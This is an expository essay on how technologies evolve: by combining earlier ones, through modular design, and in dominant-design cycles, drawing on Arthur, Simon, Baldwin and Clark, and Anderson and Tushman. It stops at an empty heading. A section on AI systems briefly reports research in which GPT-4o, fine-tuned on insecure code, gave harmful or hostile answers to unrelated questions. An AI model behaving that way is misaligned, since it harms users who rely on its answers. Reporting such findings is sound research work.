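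## How do new technologies arise from combinations of old ones?

Generalized Darwinists and their critics have argued mostly about firms. The founders of a new firm usually come from only a few older ones, whereas a single device may draw on dozens of earlier devices. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur made the combination of earlier devices central to his theory of how technology evolves.

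The novelist Samuel Butler called for an evolutionary theory of technology in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Most theories since then have followed Darwin closely. They hold that designers produce variants, the better ones survive, and small improvements add up. Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, accepts that this describes how helicopters improved once they existed, but denies that it explains how radically new technologies begin. The jet engine did not come from small changes to the piston engine, nor did the computer come from gradual changes to electromechanical calculators.

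On Arthur's account, people make new technologies by combining existing ones. The Global Positioning System, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks to work out a location from the time that signals take to travel between it and four or more satellites. *Does Technology Evolve?*, an interview with Arthur (2009), gives the laser printer as another example. In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox, wanted a computer printer that could print images and change the size of letters. After considering other ideas, he combined three existing technologies, using a computer to steer a laser beam so that it drew the page on the drum of a photocopier.

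Combination alone can't explain every new technology, because no arrangement of flint and obsidian makes a medical scanner. Arthur adds that people occasionally discover a natural effect and use existing technologies to harness it. Radar harnesses the reflection of radio waves from metal objects, but engineers needed radio equipment before they could use that effect. Most new technologies serve only their own purpose, but a few become components of many others. The amplifier that engineers built around a vacuum tube in 1912 made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves. Engineers used both in the circuits for radio broadcasting.

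Unlike a fox, whose two parents are both foxes, the laser printer has at least three sources of quite different kinds, none of them a printer. Arthur notes that combination also happens in biology, as when bacteria share genes, but he thinks it is rare there and dominant in technology.

Arthur concludes that variation and selection start to work only once a technology exists. That seems too strong, since Starkweather chose the laser over other ideas before any laser printer existed. Selection also operates at every step of the experiment Arthur offers as a demonstration.

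### Circuits that build circuits

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes an artificial world in which the technologies are logic circuits, which take in 1s and 0s and put out other 1s and 0s. A circuit's truth table lists its output for every possible input. Most runs began with a single component, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and puts out 0 only when both are 1. The researchers also gave the program a list of needs, each a truth table, ranging from turning a 1 into a 0 up to adding two eight-digit binary numbers.

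Each step of a run went as follows.

1. The program picked up to 12 components at random. About half the picks came from the NAND gate and the circuits that already met a need exactly, and nearly all the others from the circuits it had kept so far.

2. It wired them together at random, so that the outputs of some became inputs of others.

3. It compared the truth table of the result with the needs. It kept the new circuit if that circuit came closer to a need than any existing one, or did the same job with fewer parts.

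4. A circuit that it kept became a sealed component, like a chip, which later steps could use.

5. If the new circuit improved on an older one, it also took the older one's place inside every circuit that contained it.

The rule in step 3 gave credit to partly correct circuits. One circuit got two of the three output digits right when adding a pair of two-digit numbers. The program kept it, and later made a correct two-digit adder by attaching parts that fixed the remaining digit.

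Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, runs with the full list of needs produced circuits that compare two four-digit numbers and circuits that add them. With a shorter list, which held only needs that help in building adders, the program made an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Such an adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. There are $2^{16}$ possible inputs, and each could lead to any of $2^9$ outputs, so the number of possible functions of this size is

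$$(2^9)^{2^{16}} = 2^{589{,}824} \approx 10^{177{,}554}$$

Only one of them adds correctly. Random wiring with no intermediate rewards would practically never find it.

The program found the adder because it had found simpler circuits first. To add binary numbers by hand, one works from right to left, adding two digits and any carry in each column. A full adder is a circuit that does this for one column, and a row of full adders can add numbers of any length. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the short list of needs, the program did not find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate needs with random truth tables of the same size also gave worse results. A long and varied list of needs could also slow the search, and some runs with general needs took over 675,000 steps to produce a four-digit adder.

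In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur reports long stretches in which almost nothing happened. A full adder might then appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four digits would follow fairly quickly. The order of invention differed between runs, so the same complex circuit was often built from different parts. Arthur compares this to people making tools of bronze if they discover bronze before iron.

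In *An -ology of technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a reviewer of the book asked whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies come from other technologies, and what the theory lets us predict. The reviewer also considered the simulation a standard kind of genetic algorithm, a program that solves problems by random variation and selection. Arthur and Polak see a difference, because their program builds up a stock of useful parts instead of attacking one problem. The request for predictions is fair, though, and the finding about needs comes closest to meeting it. It implies that a complex technology should appear only where simpler versions or components have already proved useful. Radio, for example, was useful for communication before anyone built radar.

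Two features of the model limit how general that finding is. First, although the wiring is random, people who knew how adders work wrote the list of needs. The list therefore brings purpose into the model, and including the full adder on it was a strong hint. Second, the circuits all use the same signals, so any output fits any input. Arthur says it would be hard for a computer to judge whether papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia, could usefully combine. In *From the primordial soup to self-driving cars*, Wagner, Ortman and Maxfield (2016) use the word standards for specifications that the elements of a technology must meet, and they point out that DNA and proteins are highly standardized too. All the circuits in Arthur and Polak's model share one perfect standard, whereas engineers often have to work hard to make parts fit.

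### Two centuries of patents

Real inventors do not wire things together at random, so the model cannot show how much invention consists of combination. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) measured this with American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes that describe what is new in it. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for instance, covers measuring or testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin.

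The researchers counted patents, codes, and sets of codes. The table shows the method on five invented patents, with letters for codes.

| Patent | Its codes | Codes not seen before | Is the set new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | A, B | B | Yes |
| 3 | A, B | None | No |
| 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | Yes |
| 5 | E | None | Yes |

The five patents use five codes in four different sets. Patent 3 repeats an earlier set, so it counts as a refinement. A "combination" here can be a single code, so Patent 5 counts as a new set because no earlier patent had E alone.

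In the real data, 77% of patents have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents have only one, compared with about 12% now. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of new patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest repeated an existing set. The number of codes kept pace with the number of patents until about 1870, then grew much more slowly. There were already about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and only about 11,000 have been added since. Most new sets since then must therefore consist of old codes.

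The 161,000 patent codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, and larger sets add more combinations. Inventors use very few of them, and they don't choose at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that random choice would repeat a combination about once in 10,000 times, but 40% of patents repeat one. Many patents also combine codes from a single class. About half of the patents with several codes did so in the decades before 1930. The share fell to about 30% after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different sources, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

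The slowdown in new codes may be partly due to how patents are classified. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every earlier patent that fits it, so a code created in 1990 can get a starting date in 1880 if its definition is broad enough. Some recent technologies may not have codes of their own yet. There is less reason to doubt the steady 60% on these grounds, though it doesn't measure whether the new combinations were any good. Youn and colleagues suggest that such a constant balance between new and repeated combinations may be close to the best possible, but the ratio could have stayed the same for two centuries without being the best one.

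### Innovation in nature and in engineering

*Spaces of the possible* (Wagner and Rosen, 2014) lists nine features that biological and technological innovation share. These include trial and error, the horizontal transfer of information, the independent appearance of similar innovations, and bursts of change between quiet periods.

The circuit experiment fits all four. It proceeds by trial and error, parts pass freely between lineages, different runs reach the same function by different routes, and bursts follow the arrival of a key part. The patent record fits less well. Horizontal transfer is widespread, and codes rarely die out, with 99% of them never having gone more than seven years without a new use. But inventors often repeat earlier combinations, so their trials are far from blind. The proportion of new combinations has also stayed steady, without bursts, although a national total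 could easily hide bursts in particular fields.

Biological and technological innovation can both be described as a search for good designs in a space of possible ones. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, objects that this picture ignores how evolution generates new spaces. The objection also applies to technology. The possible logic circuits of a given size were fixed before Arthur and Polak ran their simulation, but nobody in 1800 could have listed the designs that use lasers. So the comparison holds best when people combine components from a settled stock, and worst when they harness a new effect.

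### Dozens of parents

On this account, variation and purpose are both plentiful. The other three tests are harder to apply because they concern parents and offspring. Youn and colleagues say that their data contain no meaningful notion of descent. A patent's codes cover only what is new in it, not all of its components, and its references to earlier patents mark legal boundaries, not ancestry. There is also no counterpart to DNA, and nothing in a patent measures its fitness.

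Even if we had the full list of sources for every design, heredity would be clear only for the parts. The laser in a laser printer is still a laser, but the whole printer may be no more like the photocopier it drew on than like some printer that had no part in its design. The number of offspring would also depend on whether we counted new designs, units produced or further uses of an old component.

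The Price equation still works when offspring are new designs, but only after someone decides how much of each new design to credit to each source. For example, engineers might replace three machines, P, Q and R, which run for 10, 20 and 30 hours between faults, with two new ones. X combines parts of all three and runs for 24 hours, while Y refines R and runs for 36. The average rises from 20 hours to 30.

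If P, Q and R each get a third of the credit for X, and R gets all the credit for Y, their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The selection effect is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 2 × 30)/3 − 20 = 5, which leaves 5 for transmission. Other ways of dividing the credit for X give very different answers.

| Credit for X (P, Q, R) | Selection effect | Transmission effect |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.0 | 5.0 |
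| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 8.5 | 1.5 |

Each parent supplies half of a fox cub's genes, so biologists do not have to choose how to divide credit between the parents. A printer's parts have no such natural shares. One could divide the credit by the parts' cost, number or importance to the result, and nothing in the printer makes one of these correct. A selection effect calculated for designs with dozens of sources therefore means little unless one also states the rule for dividing credit.

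Counting components instead of whole designs avoids most of the problem. Each use of a laser copies the laser's design, so we can ask whether cheaper or better components spread through more products. As with restaurants and their routines, what counts as selection depends on the population chosen. When a better full adder replaced the old one inside every larger circuit, the change was a transmission effect among the larger circuits but a selection effect among full adders.

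Components are still poor paradigm cases, because their success depends heavily on which other components exist. In Arthur and Polak's runs, a circuit could drop out of use merely because something better had replaced the only larger circuit that contained it. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, used data from language, cooking and technology to count how many designs become possible as people acquire more components. They found that the more useful of two components could become the less useful one as the stock grew. A component that spread because it was useful in one decade may therefore matter little in the next, even if it has not changed.

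## Why are some designs easier to improve piece by piece than others?

Arthur and Polak's program found an adder because it sealed each useful circuit into a component that later changes elsewhere did not disturb. Many real designs don't allow this. A cyclist can fit better brakes to a bicycle without redesigning the rest of it, but an engineer who reshapes an aircraft's wing may also have to rework the fuel tanks and the landing gear. A design's evolvability is its capacity to yield useful new variants when altered, and it depends largely on how much a change to one part disrupts the others.

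### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, addressed this question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so if he puts it down unfinished to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

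Suppose that the chance of an interruption is $p$ at each part. To add part number $k$, a watchmaker must first have assembled the other $k-1$, and if the phone rings he must do all of it again. The expected number of steps is therefore

$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1} + 1}{1-p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}$$

With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each ten-part assembly and makes 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 large and the watch itself), for a total of about 1,174 steps. Hora is nearly 2,000 times as productive. Simon's own figure was about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in suggestions for a classroom discussion of Simon's paper at MIT, explains that Simon compared the work each man loses per interruption when he should have compared the work lost per finished assembly.

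Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption at each step is one in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about 1.5 times as productive. With no interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, because he has no subassemblies to join. Simon concluded that complex systems that arise by evolution will mostly consist of stable parts within parts, but this follows only where setbacks are frequent relative to the size of the thing being built.

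### Interdependence and local peaks

Both watchmakers know what a finished watch looks like, but someone improving a design does not know the best version in advance and has to try changes to see which ones help. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model describes this kind of search. A design has $N$ parts, and each part comes in two versions. Each part makes a contribution that depends on its own version and on the versions of $K$ other parts. These contributions are random numbers, and the design's score is their average. *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins* (2008) describes how raising $K$ from 0 to $N-1$ turns a smooth landscape of scores into a rugged one. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a higher $K$ means less smoothness.

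Suppose a designer changes one part at a time and keeps a change only if the score rises. If $K$ is 0, each part has a better version whatever the others are, so she always ends up with the best design. If $K$ is $N-1$, changing one part changes every contribution, so the new score is unrelated to the old one. She stops at a local peak, a design that no single change improves, and it is usually not the best one.

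A design is a peak if it scores higher than each of the $N$ designs that differ from it in one part. In this extreme case, all $N+1$ scores are unrelated, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and a given design has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being a peak. With sixteen parts there are 65,536 designs, so on average 65,536/17, or about 3,855, are peaks.

The cases in between are simplest when the parts fall into separate groups, and each part depends on all the others in its group and on nothing outside it. The number of peaks in the whole design is then the product of the numbers in the groups. For 16 parts:

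| Parts in each group | $K$ | Local peaks, on average | Tests needed to be sure of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 105 | 64 |
| 8 | 7 | 809 | 512 |
| 16 | 15 | 3,855 | 65,536 |

The last column assumes that the designer can test each group by itself. Each of the four groups has four parts and 16 possible versions, so she can try every version of every group in 64 tests. If the groups overlapped, the number of peaks would be somewhat different, but she could no longer test the groups separately.

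The best peak also becomes harder to find by local search as $K$ rises, according to *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008). Higher peaks do tend to be wider, so searches from more starting points lead up to them. Both findings come from small landscapes, because the researchers checked every possible design. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) puts the practical limit for doing so at about 18 parts. Real products have far more parts, and their links are not random.

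### Design rules and hidden modules

An engineer, unlike Kauffman's designer, can change which parts depend on each other. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark study this in *Design Rules: The Power of Modularity* (2000). Modularity means dividing a system into parts that people can change separately. Designers first fix conventions for how the parts will fit together, which Baldwin and Clark call design rules. Everyone can see these rules and has to follow them. All other decisions stay hidden inside a module, where its designers can change them without telling anyone.

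Baldwin and Clark's main example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM settled in advance how processors, memory and disk drives would exchange data, so separate teams could design them. Within a few years other companies were selling disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) give three purposes for dividing a design this way: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future.

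Saltzer makes a related point about internet addresses. Nobody could centrally choose a unique name for each of 450 million computers, so a central body hands out "edu", whoever runs "edu" hands out "mit", and somebody at MIT names the machines. This kind of hierarchy delegates decisions rather than protecting half-finished work, so it would not help Tempus and Hora.

Baldwin and Clark list six operators, which are the basic changes that people can make to a modular design.

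| Operator | What designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divide a design into modules | Make the keyboard separate from the computer |
| Substituting | Replace a module with another that does the same job | Fit a faster disk drive |
| Augmenting | Add a new module | Plug in a camera |
| Excluding | Leave a module out | Sell the computer without a screen |
| Inverting | Turn something that several modules each did for themselves into a shared, visible module | Give all programs one common way to print |
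| Porting | Make a module work in another system | Adapt a program to a rival's computer |

Substituting is the closest to selection. Once the rules for disk drives are fixed, drives form their own population, in which designs vary and buyers keep the better ones.

### Why several small trials beat one large one

Modularity helps because designers can keep the good redesigns of individual parts and discard the bad ones. Suppose a product has four parts, and redesigning any part is equally likely to make the product one point better or one point worse, with no way to tell which without testing.

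If the product is undivided, the designers have to accept or reject all four new parts together. The total is four points better with probability 1/16 and two points better with probability 4/16. Otherwise they keep the old version. The average gain is 4 × 1/16 + 2 × 4/16 = 0.75 points. If the four parts are modules, the designers keep each new part that helps and drop the rest. Each module gains half a point on average, so the product gains an average of 2 points.

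| Redesigns tried | Average gain, undivided product | Average gain, four modules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 3.75 |

If redesigning a module costs a quarter as much as redesigning the whole product, the two columns cost the same. One round of module trials then gains about as much as four complete redesigns, and matching two rounds takes twelve.

Baldwin and Clark use a bell curve in place of the coin toss. Let $\sigma$ be the spread (standard deviation) of results when designers redesign the whole product, and let $Q(k)$ be the average value of the best of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve, counted as zero if none of them beats the existing design. $Q(1)$ is about 0.40 and $Q(2)$ about 0.68. The undivided product gains $\sigma Q(k)$. If it consists of $j$ equal modules, each has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{j}$, and the gain is

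$$j \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{j}} \times Q(k) = \sigma \sqrt{j}\; Q(k)$$

In Baldwin and Clark's model, splitting a design into four modules doubles the expected gain from redesigning it, and splitting it into nine triples the gain, because designers can keep the new modules that are better and discard the rest. Baldwin and Clark call this gain option value. For the same reason, an investor is better off holding separate options on several shares than a single option on the whole bundle. Uncertainty about how well the new modules will work increases option value, since designers keep the successes without having to accept the failures.

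According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, the value of a module depends on how widely the results of redesigning it vary, how much an independent experiment costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. Visibility limits the other two. A new disk drive affects nothing else if it follows the rules, but a new set of basic processor instructions may force programmers to rewrite every program.

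### What modularity costs

The example leaves out the cost of creating the four modules. Somebody has to write the rules and test whether the parts work together. For a single round of trials, dividing the product is worthwhile only if this work costs less than 1.25 points, the difference between the two gains. Most of the cost comes at the beginning, when designers know least about which parts interact.

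Modular products also tend to perform less well than the best integrated ones. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) cites the view that modular designs suit cases where flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. A phone with a removable battery needs a wall around the battery, a catch and a connector, which take up space that a larger battery could have used. Saltzer notes that Simon's paper gives no arguments against hierarchy, and he offers some. A hierarchical design may need more components and may rule out a function that somebody needs. The right way to divide the system may also be hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible.

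A system can also be divided too finely. Suppose one team designs an engine and another designs the gearbox, and each part needs to suit the other. Each team adapts its part to the other's current design, which is changing at the same time, so both have to adapt again. The simulation in *Modularity and Innovation* produces cycles of this kind when designers split a system into smaller modules than its real dependencies allow, and performance then stops improving. Dividing a system too little makes the search slow and leads it to settle early on an inferior design, but the simulation suggests that this is the less serious mistake.

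The first volume of *Design Rules* showed why a modular design might be worth more. Baldwin's second volume, *Design Rules 2: How Technology Shapes Organizations* (2024), adds that it matters who owns the parts, and examines which kinds of organisation suit which technologies. In a flow process such as car assembly, every step depends on the one before, so a single bottleneck limits the output of the whole line. This suits a company that controls all the steps and can move resources to the bottleneck. A platform, such as a personal computer for which anyone can write programs, has many optional parts of uncertain value, which suits many independent firms that each try their own ideas.

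### How far a change spreads in software

Source code shows which files use which others, so software is a good place to measure dependence. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin compared Linux, an operating system that scattered volunteers had developed, with the Mozilla web browser, which came from the company Netscape. For each, they made a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every file and a mark wherever one file depends on another. They then traced indirect dependencies, because if file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C may affect A.

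They used the grid to calculate the average share of files that a change to one file could reach. This was about 17% in the Mozilla code that Netscape made public in 1998, and between 5% and 6% in a version of Linux of similar size. Later in 1998 Mozilla's developers reorganised the code to make it more modular, and the figure fell below 3%, lower than in a comparable version of Linux. Mozilla was still a web browser, so its function had not determined how much its parts depended on each other.

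TIM Review (2009) points out that the comparison depended critically on choosing versions with similar numbers of files, because the measure changes with size. The measure also counts the files a change could reach, not those programmers had to alter.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested whether products mirror the organisations that make them. They compared pairs of programs that do similar jobs, one from a company and one from a loosely connected group. In every pair the loosely connected group's program was more modular, and a change could spread up to eight times as far in the company's program. People who seldom talk to each other can hardly build a program whose parts depend heavily on one another, though such projects may also fail to attract volunteers in the first place.

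Neither study shows that modular code improves faster. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin came closer in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, which followed one commercial program through six major releases. Components with many links were more likely to survive from one release to the next, but they needed more unplanned changes to those links. New components were more modular than the old ones.

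A component may last because it is good or because removing it would break too many other things. An evolutionary account of design has to allow for both, since counting survivors doesn't distinguish them. Old code may have low modularity because the entangled components are the ones programmers could not remove.

### Connections and the pace of cost decline

The cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage, typically 20%, each time total production doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposes an explanation of this rate, using a simplified version of an earlier model by Philip Auerswald and colleagues. A technology has $n$ components, and each affects its own cost and the costs of $d-1$ others. Each step of the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for every component it affects, including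 itself. The technology changes only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

With one component whose new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that a trial helps equals the present cost. A component that costs 0.5 improves on half of all trials, and one that costs 0.01 on one trial in a hundred. Each success cuts the cost by about half, but successes become rarer, and the average cost after $t$ trials is $1/(1+t)$. When $d$ costs change together, a trial helps only if their total falls, which becomes rare much sooner. In the long run the total cost follows

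$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. With $\gamma = 1$ this gives:

| Components that change together ($d$) | Fall in cost when trials double | Factor by which trials must grow to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 29% | 4 |
| 3 | 21% | 8 |
| 4 | 16% | 16 |

The number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, although with more components it takes longer for improvement to become steady. A large design with few links between its components can therefore eventually improve as fast as a small one.

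In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component's cost can fall whenever anyone improves a group that includes it, so how fast it improves depends on the size of the smallest such group. The component that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the total cost and limits how fast the whole design improves. A design with one such bottleneck improves in rare, large jumps, while a design with several equal bottlenecks improves steadily. Bursts of progress can therefore come from the structure of the design, even when effort is constant.

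McNerney and colleagues tested their formula against simulations, not real products. They suggest mapping the connections within many technologies and comparing them with the historical fall in costs, but $\gamma$ is hard to measure on its own, and nobody records how many attempts engineers have made. Their model also assumes blind trials, and they accept that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes such models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. So the model gives a good reason to expect tightly connected designs to improve more slowly, but not yet a measurement of how much more slowly.

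### When the links change

In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark used the term "architectural innovation" for changes that leave a product's parts much the same but alter the links between them. They studied it among makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Early aligners pressed a patterned mask against the wafer, which damaged the mask. Proximity aligners used nearly the same components but left a tiny gap between mask and wafer, and the accuracy of that gap depended on how the components worked together.

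Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older machines, added a gap-setting mechanism to its existing design in 1973. Customers seldom used it because the gap was not accurate enough. Kasper's engineers blamed their customers' processes, and when they examined Canon's successful proximity aligner, they mistook it for a copy of their own machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Almost every new generation of aligner brought a new industry leader.

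Henderson and Clark argue that a firm builds its teams and habits of communication around the components of its current product. Once the design is stable, engineers stop discussing the links between components, so they have no routine for noticing when those links change. This is a harmful effect of the mirroring between products and organisations. The explanation fits Kasper well, but it rests on a few generations of machines in one small industry, and the researchers already knew who had failed when they looked for reasons. If Henderson and Clark are right, the routines that help a firm improve modules also keep it from noticing changes in the rules.

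### Which parts of an AI system can people replace?

An AI product usually contains a model and a good deal of other software, and the parts around the model are the easiest to change. Tools are programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. With retrieval, separate software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the operator can update the system's information by replacing a document. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train without changing the original weights, so removing it restores the original model.

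Changing one part of an AI system can force changes in others. A company can improve a calculator tool without telling anyone, but if it changes the request format, every system that uses the tool has to change too. Retrieval software often stores documents as lists of numbers calculated by a particular model, so replacing that model means processing the whole collection again. An adapter depends on the exact weights it was trained with, so developers who move to a new base model generally have to train their adapters again.

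A model's weights are not divided into modules that can be changed separately, because ordinary training adjusts all of them together. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; extended version in *Nature*, January 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Still, unlike replacing a disk drive, fine-tuning a model for one task can change its behavior on others.

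Some researchers have tried to train models whose parts are easier to separate. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that biology articles changed only a reserved part of the weights, then deleted that part. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which left each part with few connections. The groups of weights that carried out simple tasks were then about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But such models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability.

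FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues released in 2025, is closest to Baldwin and Clark's scheme. Several organisations each train a module on their own private data, without sharing it, alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. The operator can then combine the modules and leave any of them out when running the system. The modules fit together only because they all started from the public model, which serves the same purpose as IBM's rules. Improving the public model requires training every module again.

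## Why do technologies settle on one design, and what unsettles them?

Makers of disk drives followed IBM's rules for the System/360 because so many customers already owned the machines. Many industries settle on a common design without any one company setting the rules, and researchers describe this process as a cycle. It starts with a technological discontinuity, a new way of doing something that greatly changes cost or performance. An era of ferment follows, in which many designs compete until most producers adopt the same one, called the dominant design. Producers then make small improvements until another discontinuity restarts the cycle.

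### Cars, aircraft and light bulbs

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed much of this account in the 1970s, partly from the history of American cars. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes how Ford developed and sold five different engines between 1905 and 1909, with two to six cylinders. Craftsmen made them with general-purpose tools in a workshop that could easily switch from one engine to another. The Model T came out of these trials in 1909. Within 15 years Ford was making two million engines of that design a year in the most efficient factory of its time, and had changed nothing fundamental about the car.

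Abernathy and Utterback attribute this shift to what makers and buyers learn about a product. When it is new, nobody is sure what people will use it for, so makers try very different versions and need flexible tools and skilled staff. As its uses become clearer, buyers can compare products, and makers compete more on price. Specialised machines then become worth building, but they make the design hard to change, because even a small change to the product may require changes throughout the factory.

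Aircraft followed a similar course. The DC-3 of 1936 was the most economical large, fast aircraft that could fly long distances, although other aircraft were larger, faster or had a longer range. There was no major innovation in commercial aircraft design until the jets of the 1950s, but refinements to the DC-3 idea cut airlines' costs per passenger-mile by a further 50%. Small improvements also added up in light bulbs. Between 1909 and 1955, the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to $0.20 while its light output rose by 175%.

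The number of firms also tends to rise and fall with the cycle. More than 100 companies each spent at least five years in the American car industry. By Utterback's count, the number active peaked at 75 in 1923, and 23 of them left or merged in the next two years. Utterback attributes such rapid falls, called shake-outs, to the dominant design, which shifts competition towards efficient production, where many firms cannot keep up. Typically four or five large firms remain.

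### Cement, glass and minicomputers

In 1990 the management researchers Anderson and Tushman tested the cycle on cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). They defined a discontinuity as a sudden large jump in the best available performance, such as the output of the largest cement kiln or the speed of a minicomputer's processor. A dominant design was a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, that made up more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

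*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, a summary of the paper, lists nine predictions, two of them about eras of ferment. Anderson and Tushman expected more new designs to appear in these eras than in the quiet periods between them, and each era to be shorter than the last when successive discontinuities built on the same skills. The table gives the other seven predictions with their results.

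| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Where patents offer little protection, one standard follows each discontinuity | Generally true |
| Sales peak after the dominant design emerges | Always true |
| The discontinuity does not itself become the dominant design | It never did |
| The dominant design is behind the best available performance when it becomes dominant | True |
| Eras of ferment last longer when the discontinuity makes existing skills useless | Their length did depend on the effect on skills |
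| Newcomers set the standard when existing skills become useless, and established firms when they keep their value | The type of firm did depend on the effect on skills |
| Most technical progress happens outside the quiet periods | Eras of ferment accounted for most of it |

Buyers have good reason to hold back during an era of ferment, because they may buy the design that loses, and they can misjudge which one that will be. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to connect terminals and computers chose between local area networks and data PBXs, switches that worked much like telephone exchanges. According to Appendix A of *History of Computer Communications*, sales of data PBXs rose from $45 million in 1982 to $119 million in 1984, but local area networks had won by 1986.

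The findings about discontinuities and the technical frontier depend partly on definitions. The first rotary cement kilns were soon obsolete and never became the standard, but the basic idea did, and cement makers still use rotary kilns. Similarly, a design that wins half the market usually suits ordinary customers, whereas the record for speed or size often belongs to something expensive and specialised, so we should expect dominant designs to lag behind such records.

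The result on technical progress depends on how one measures progress. Measuring peak performance favours eras of ferment, because a discontinuity is defined as a large jump in peak performance. Measuring cost would give more weight to the quiet periods, when bulbs became cheaper and airlines' costs fell. Three industries also provide few cycles to generalise from.

### Skills that lose their value

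Tushman and Anderson distinguished two kinds of discontinuity in an earlier paper, from 1986. Competence-enhancing changes build on what established firms already know how to do, while competence-destroying changes make much of that knowledge useless. For example, firms whose strength was their skilled glassblowers lost most of their advantage when Michael Owens's automatic machine of 1903 could make bottles without them.

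In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986), as summarised on AcaWiki, Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement and minicomputers. They predicted that competence-enhancing changes would strengthen established firms and discourage newcomers, while competence-destroying changes would bring newcomers in. The evidence supported both predictions, although the airlines had no competence-destroying change.

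Whether a technological change destroys competence depends on the firm. Jet engines required new knowledge from companies that made piston engines, but airlines could run jets with their existing routes, crews and booking offices. The architectural changes that defeated Kasper Instruments are harder to classify, because Kasper's knowledge of the components kept its value but its knowledge of how they fitted together did not.

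Semiconductors show how newcomers can win. In John Tilton's figures, reported by Utterback, 13 major product innovations appeared between 1950 and 1968, eight of them in the first seven years. Three newcomers, Fairchild, IBM and Texas Instruments, introduced half of the 13. General Electric, Philco and RCA, which had made vacuum tubes, introduced a quarter and put more effort into production methods. By 1966 the newcomers had 42% of the market and the older producers 18%. Better production methods became decisive only after 1968, once product innovation had slowed.

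### What counts as the same design?

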